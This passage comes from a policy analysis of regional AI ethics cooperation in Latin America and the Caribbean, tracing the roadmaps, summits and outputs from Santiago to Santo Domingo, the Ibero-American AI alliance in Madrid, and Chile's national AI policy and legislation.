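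The OECD's list omits seven of the 20 signatories that Radio Nuevo Mundo named in 2023 (Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname and Venezuela) and adds Panama and Curaçao. Four of the seven, including Argentina, had been in Cartagena only two months before, so their absence from the list is weak evidence that they had lost interest in regional work on AI. The other three, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Venezuela, are on neither 2024 list.

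The lists from Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo have ten governments in common: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. The smaller Caribbean states, already poorly represented in Santiago, are almost absent from this group.

### The 2024–2025 roadmap

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) has five areas and 11 products:

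| Area | Products |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A map of AI rules and governance in the region; a method for drafting regulation; a mechanism for coordination against AI-amplified disinformation |
| Skills and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for leaders and decision-makers |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchanges and a guide on gender; a study of racism and discrimination in public security |
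| Environment and climate | A guide to using AI for environmental protection and disaster risk; a study of AI's own environmental risks |
| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on governing training data |

Eight of the 11 are documents, and the other three mainly bring people together. None obliges a government to change its laws, but they are far more concrete than the Santiago proclamations because an outsider can check whether a study exists.

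The method for drafting regulation follows most directly from Santiago, where the governments agreed to start analysing whether they needed new AI laws. It was to cover the design of rules and the supervision of compliance, and to take account of the circumstances of the region's governments. UNESCO and CAF would help countries apply it on request. The same product included annual reports on the region's use of tools such as UNESCO's readiness and ethical impact assessments. These reports would show which governments had acted on their Santiago promise to take those tools into account.

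The public security study was to examine bias in AI systems and how the region's security services use them. The researchers were to consider how gender, ethnicity and economic position combine to make some people more vulnerable. This brought the process closer to addressing police surveillance, which the Santiago ministers had left out. A study can give legislators evidence for rules that stop police from using biased systems, though it cannot stop them itself.

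The working group was to convene a subgroup of the national institutions that deal with disinformation, to exchange good practice and develop joint initiatives, with special attention to elections. Here and elsewhere in the roadmap, the officials dealt openly with generative AI, unlike the ministers in Santiago.

The computing study addressed another weak point in the Santiago text, the sharing of infrastructure. It was to estimate current and future demand, identify existing regional projects, and work out how countries could finance and share computing centres. The findings could inform an investment decision, but the roadmap contains no commitment to make one.

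Governments and the working group were to lead the work through subgroups on different areas, with technical and financial support from UNESCO and CAF. The roadmap does not assign individual products to countries or give them budgets. The subgroups still had to agree on each product's scope, intermediate milestones and the parties involved. All this had to be finished within 12 months unless they agreed on an exception. The officials had already granted one for the recommendations on training data.

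The working group was to check progress every six months. The roadmap's English version uses the ambiguous word "biannual", but the Spanish original, the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), uses *semestral*, which can only mean twice a year. The group was to present the results to the ministers at the annual summits. The roadmap provides for publishing countries' AI policies and projects in UNESCO's online observatory, but not the six-monthly reviews.

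## What has the process produced since Montevideo?

Since October 2024 the process has produced a third summit, a third declaration and a second roadmap, but few publicly visible results from the first roadmap. Neither MinCiencia's history of the working group nor the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a database entry on the text that ministers adopted in June 2026, names a finished product. Governments did more at home in the same period, but Chile, the best-documented case, had begun much of its work before the first summit.

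### The eleven products of the first roadmap

Ten of the 11 products were due within 12 months, by October 2025. The *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* says the officials considered feasibility and the available technical help when they chose the products, so they presumably thought the list was realistic.

In the table, "not found" means a search for the product by name turned up no published version. "Unconfirmed" means there is no firm evidence either way. "Related work" means someone has done something similar without presenting it as part of the roadmap. None of these labels means "not done", because officials can finish a study and circulate it only among themselves.

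| Product | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Map of AI rules and governance | Not found | None |
| Method for drafting regulation, with annual reports | Unconfirmed | National readiness assessments, which are separate documents |
| Coordination against disinformation | Unconfirmed | A new specialist group in the second roadmap |
| AI literacy framework | Unconfirmed | None |
| Workshops for leaders | Related work | UNESCO courses in Ecuador and Chile |
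| Gender exchanges and guide | Unconfirmed | An online course in the second roadmap |
| Study of racism and discrimination in public security | Not found | None |
| Guide to AI for the environment and disaster risk | Unconfirmed | None |
| Study of AI's environmental risks | Unconfirmed | None |
| Study of demand for high-performance computing | Related work | A study by CAF, Chile and the Dominican Republic, unfinished in early 2026 |
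| Recommendations on training data | Unconfirmed; allowed more than 12 months | A data standard in the second roadmap |

The computing study is the easiest roadmap item to trace. MinCiencia reported that Chile, the Dominican Republic and the development bank CAF were working on a pre-feasibility study for a regional network of supercomputing centres. This overlaps heavily with the study in the roadmap, although the ministry did not link the two. Chile also backed ESCALA, a similar Inter-American Development Bank project for a federated regional network. In April 2025 Chile chose two national supercomputing projects, but neither had received its funding when the ministry wrote its handover report in early 2026.

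The training is harder to match to the roadmap, which promised workshops for decision-makers across the region. Digital Watch's *Ecuador and Latin America expand skills in ethical AI with UNESCO training* describes a programme for 30 senior Ecuadorian officials, including some from the Ombudsman's Office and the data protection authority. A second course, of 20 hours, was to teach telecommunications and electoral officials to use UNESCO's readiness assessment. The training is useful, but UNESCO aimed to reach only 60 officials.

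A search failed to find two products, the map of AI rules and the public security study, which are among the more important. The working group wanted the map as a basis for later roadmaps, but the ministers approved the second roadmap with no map publicly available. The study was the only product about how police use AI.

The ministers in Santo Domingo took a more favorable view. According to the OECD, they valued the results of the first roadmap and noted that it had "enabled progress in developing regional instruments", which would be true even if every instrument were still a draft.

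### The delayed third summit

The ministers decided in Montevideo to meet every year, but they did not meet in 2025. As late as 15 September, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates as 2 and 3 October. The organising committee then appears to have cancelled the meeting with less than three weeks' notice.

MinCiencia said the committee moved the summit to the first quarter of 2026 to "safeguard and strengthen the process" and to secure political participation at the highest level. The second reason suggests that too few ministers had confirmed, although the ministry did not say so. The ministry also saw some benefit in the delay, which would give officials more time to reach consensus and prepare better documents.

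The summit was postponed again and opened on 25 June 2026, almost 21 months after the ministers had last met. The committee's explanation covers only the first postponement. The deadline for the first roadmap had passed more than eight months before the summit opened, with no earlier summit at which to report on it. Chile, which had started the process, had also changed government by then.

### What the ministers agreed in Santo Domingo

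The Dominican government's technology office, OGTIC, organised the two-day summit with UNESCO and CAF. Delegations came from more than 20 countries, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), an article on the science news site SciDev.Net. The article does not list the countries, so they cannot be compared with the 20 signatories of 2023.

The second roadmap, for 2026–2027, has the same five areas as the first and again gives governments 12 months. The OECD lists these planned outputs:

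- a Regional Group of Disinformation and AI Specialists;
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents;
- an open online course on bringing a gender perspective into AI policy;
- a regional standard for data infrastructure;
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out uses of data.

The ministers described the new roadmap as a move from planning to active implementation. This doesn't fit well with their praise for the results of the first roadmap, which was already meant for implementation and had its own 12-month timeline.

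Several decisions repeat those of Montevideo. The ministers made the working group permanent, although the *Declaración de Montevideo* had already called it a space for "permanent dialogue". They also established annual summits a second time, after missing a year, and again made the group responsible for following up on the roadmap, updating it and coordinating with other networks. Repeating decisions can be useful after a long gap, particularly where governments have changed, but it adds no new powers. The OECD's account still describes the working group as the permanent body and does not mention the intergovernmental council.

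UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) presents the outcome as "a further step", with concrete priorities and stronger arrangements for cooperation. The priorities are indeed concrete, and the clearest change in the arrangements is that the chair now has a stated term. The Dominican Republic took over the chair from Uruguay for 2026–2027 at the close of the summit, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

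The disinformation group is the most distinctive new element. The first roadmap called for a subgroup of the national institutions that deal with disinformation. The new group is to bring together technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations to monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. They may agree on evidence more easily than officials from 20 governments would, but they cannot instruct an electoral authority to act on it.

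Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, told SciDev.Net that a group producing tools and literacy on the subject was "very valuable" because fake news endangers democracy. Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, pointed out that nobody has a mathematical way to separate true from false statements in what generative models produce, a difficulty that a playbook will not remove. She also worried that schools and media outlets that adopt these models without much thought help spread falsehoods and erase the region's historical memory. Neither expert attended the summit.

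### The missing word "sovereignty"

Lecumberry's main criticism was that the ministers had left out the word "sovereignty", which was in the previous declaration. To him, sovereignty means making use of knowledge generated by and for the region.

Others at the summit used the word "sovereignty" freely. On 24 June, the day before the ministers met, Globethics and UNESCO held a side event for civil society and universities. At the preparatory meeting, Adriana Baravalle of Universidad Austral argued that without sovereignty over their data and infrastructure, the region's countries remain "in a subordinate position" (Globethics, *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The participants' position paper, *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (Globethics, 2026), breaks sovereignty down into shared computing infrastructure, independent capacity to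 audit AI systems, training and keeping specialists, and using UNESCO's readiness assessment to find each country's gaps.

In that sense, sovereignty depends mostly on money and computing hardware. The Montevideo ministers used the word, but 20 months later the region had no shared computing centre. LatamGPT, a language model for the region developed by CENIA, is probably the most tangible piece of regional cooperation on AI in these years, though it began as a CENIA proposal in 2023 and is not on the first roadmap. More than 50 institutions in 15 countries have collaborated on it, and CAF agreed to contribute 250,000 dollars. But the project has relied on American companies. CENIA built the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 and ran the preliminary training on Amazon's cloud, according to MinCiencia.

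Still, Lecumberry has a point about direction, because a government that has endorsed sovereignty as a goal is easier to press for a budget than one that has endorsed only "accessible" infrastructure. The ministers' reason for dropping the word "sovereignty" is unknown. Some delegations may have objected to it, and events in Madrid that November make this plausible.

### The search for a common voice

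The hope in Santiago was that the region would take part in the UN's work on AI as a bloc. It had a good opportunity to do so ten days after the Santo Domingo summit, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

Civil society prepared for it. Globethics consulted organisations through a regional survey, an online meeting on 19 June and the side event in Santo Domingo, where the programme listed El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, Egriselda López, among the high-level speakers, according to Globethics (2026). The resulting paper goes much further than any of the ministers' declarations. It calls for:

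- binding international instruments, and ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty;
- bans on AI systems that are incompatible with human rights, whoever uses them and for whatever purpose;
- a right for civil society and academia to take part in AI governance, and to request audits where there are serious risks;
- a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights.

UNESCO co-organised the side event and OGTIC supported it, so the process helped these groups to speak together, though they spoke for themselves and not for the region's governments. It is unclear whether the governments took a joint position in Geneva, and the OECD mentions none in its summary of what they had agreed in Santo Domingo. The groups called regional coordination "still-incipient" and argued that common positions would give the region more weight in negotiations.

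Four months later, most members of a different group of governments agreed on a common text. On 3 November 2026, ministers from the Ibero-American community (Spain, Portugal, Andorra and 19 Latin American countries) met in Madrid. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026) reported that twenty countries launched an AI alliance with voluntary contributions of up to 500,000 euros a year. The alliance aims to strengthen digital and cultural sovereignty and build a common AI agenda, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026). El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) lists the accompanying Madrid Declaration's 13 priorities for "safe, ethical and responsible" AI.

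Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the alliance and the declaration, which otherwise had broad support, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Both countries had signed in Santiago and had backed dialogue on common positions in the Cartagena text published by MinTIC.

Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina again stayed out of the AI agreements at the leaders' summit that followed. He also rejected those on academic mobility and care, so Argentina was probably not objecting to AI ethics in particular. In *Alianzas en IA, emergencias y educación*, Martin counted four main alliances among the summit's results and treated the reservations as isolated.

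Madrid is an imperfect test of the Santiago process because the Ibero-American community includes Spain and Portugal but not Jamaica, Suriname, Saint Lucia, or Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which all signed in Santiago. If the reported total of 20 is right, 14 of the 16 Santiago signatories that do belong to the community joined the alliance. That is enough for a joint project but not for a regional bloc at the UN, where a position without Argentina, one of Latin America's largest economies, would not be the region's position.

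### National policy: the example of Chile

Gisselle Burbano, UNESCO's head of AI ethics for Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the most important indicator is how many countries turn their commitments into concrete public policies, "not how many documents are produced". This test is sensible, but it is also convenient for UNESCO, because its first roadmap consisted mainly of documents that are hard to find. Policies are also hard to attribute to the process, because a government may adopt an AI policy for many reasons.

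Chile should be a favourable case because it hosted the first summit and was the first chair of the working group. The government finished revising its national AI policy in 2024, drawing on the previous year's readiness assessment. The new policy covers subjects missing from the 2021 version, such as algorithmic transparency and protection against synthetic content. That year the science ministry also issued guidelines on AI for public services, covering transparency, personal data and discrimination. A network of contact officials grew to 18 ministries and agencies, and a council of ministers for AI first met in 2025.

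The AI bill has faced more difficulty. Members of Congress introduced a first proposal in April 2023, six months before the Santiago summit, but MinCiencia thought the proposal focused too much on control. The government presented its own bill on 7 May 2024 and merged the two. The responsible committee in the Chamber of Deputies held 41 public hearings and unanimously approved the bill in principle. The finance committee then objected to the only article it had to examine, which funded one new head of department, and the government later removed the article.

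The full Chamber approved the bill in principle by 63 votes to 47, with six abstentions. MinCiencia dates this vote to May 2025 in one place and to 4 August in another. August is more likely, because the first committee reported only in mid-May and the finance committee's review came after that. The committee worked through more than 100 amendments by 6 October. The Chamber then passed the bill to the Senate without the parts that had failed in separate votes. When MinCiencia wrote its handover report in early 2026, the Senate committee had not begun its debate. The bill still needed two votes in the full Senate and, if senators changed it, another in the Chamber.

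The declaration is unlikely to have caused all this, because the readiness assessment, the policy review and the first legislative proposal were under way before the ministers signed it. The government's bill came six months after the summit and fits the promise made in Santiago to analyse the need for new law. But the bill classifies AI uses by risk and bans some, which the declaration does not do. MinCiencia named UNESCO's and the OECD's principles and the EU's rules as influences, but not the declaration. Hosting the summit may have made it politically harder for the government to neglect the bill, but the declaration mostly accompanied a policy that Chile was already pursuing.

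The Dominican Republic is a more recent example with a similar difficulty. On the opening day of its own summit, the government announced that it would approve an AI ethics code by decree within days. Fernández (2026) reported in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* that the code would govern how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. The summit clearly gave the government an occasion to announce the code, and perhaps a deadline, but officials must have drafted it beforehand.

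Countries' regional engagement is also a poor predictor of their domestic policy. Globethics cites a 2026 index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research organisation, that scores countries on AI and democratic values. Argentina received nine points, Chile and Brazil eight each, and the Dominican Republic, the working group's new chair, five.

The best evidence of a wider effect is the spread of the readiness assessment. Globethics notes that eight governments in the region published their reports between April 2025 and the closing date of the 2026 index. That brought the total to 14, of which 12 had signed in Santiago, so more than half of the signatories have now published an assessment. The Montevideo ministers had already expressed interest in having every country complete one, and the summits may well have encouraged some governments to finish. But UNESCO promotes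 the same assessment worldwide, and Antigua and Barbuda and Curaçao published theirs without signing the Santiago Declaration.
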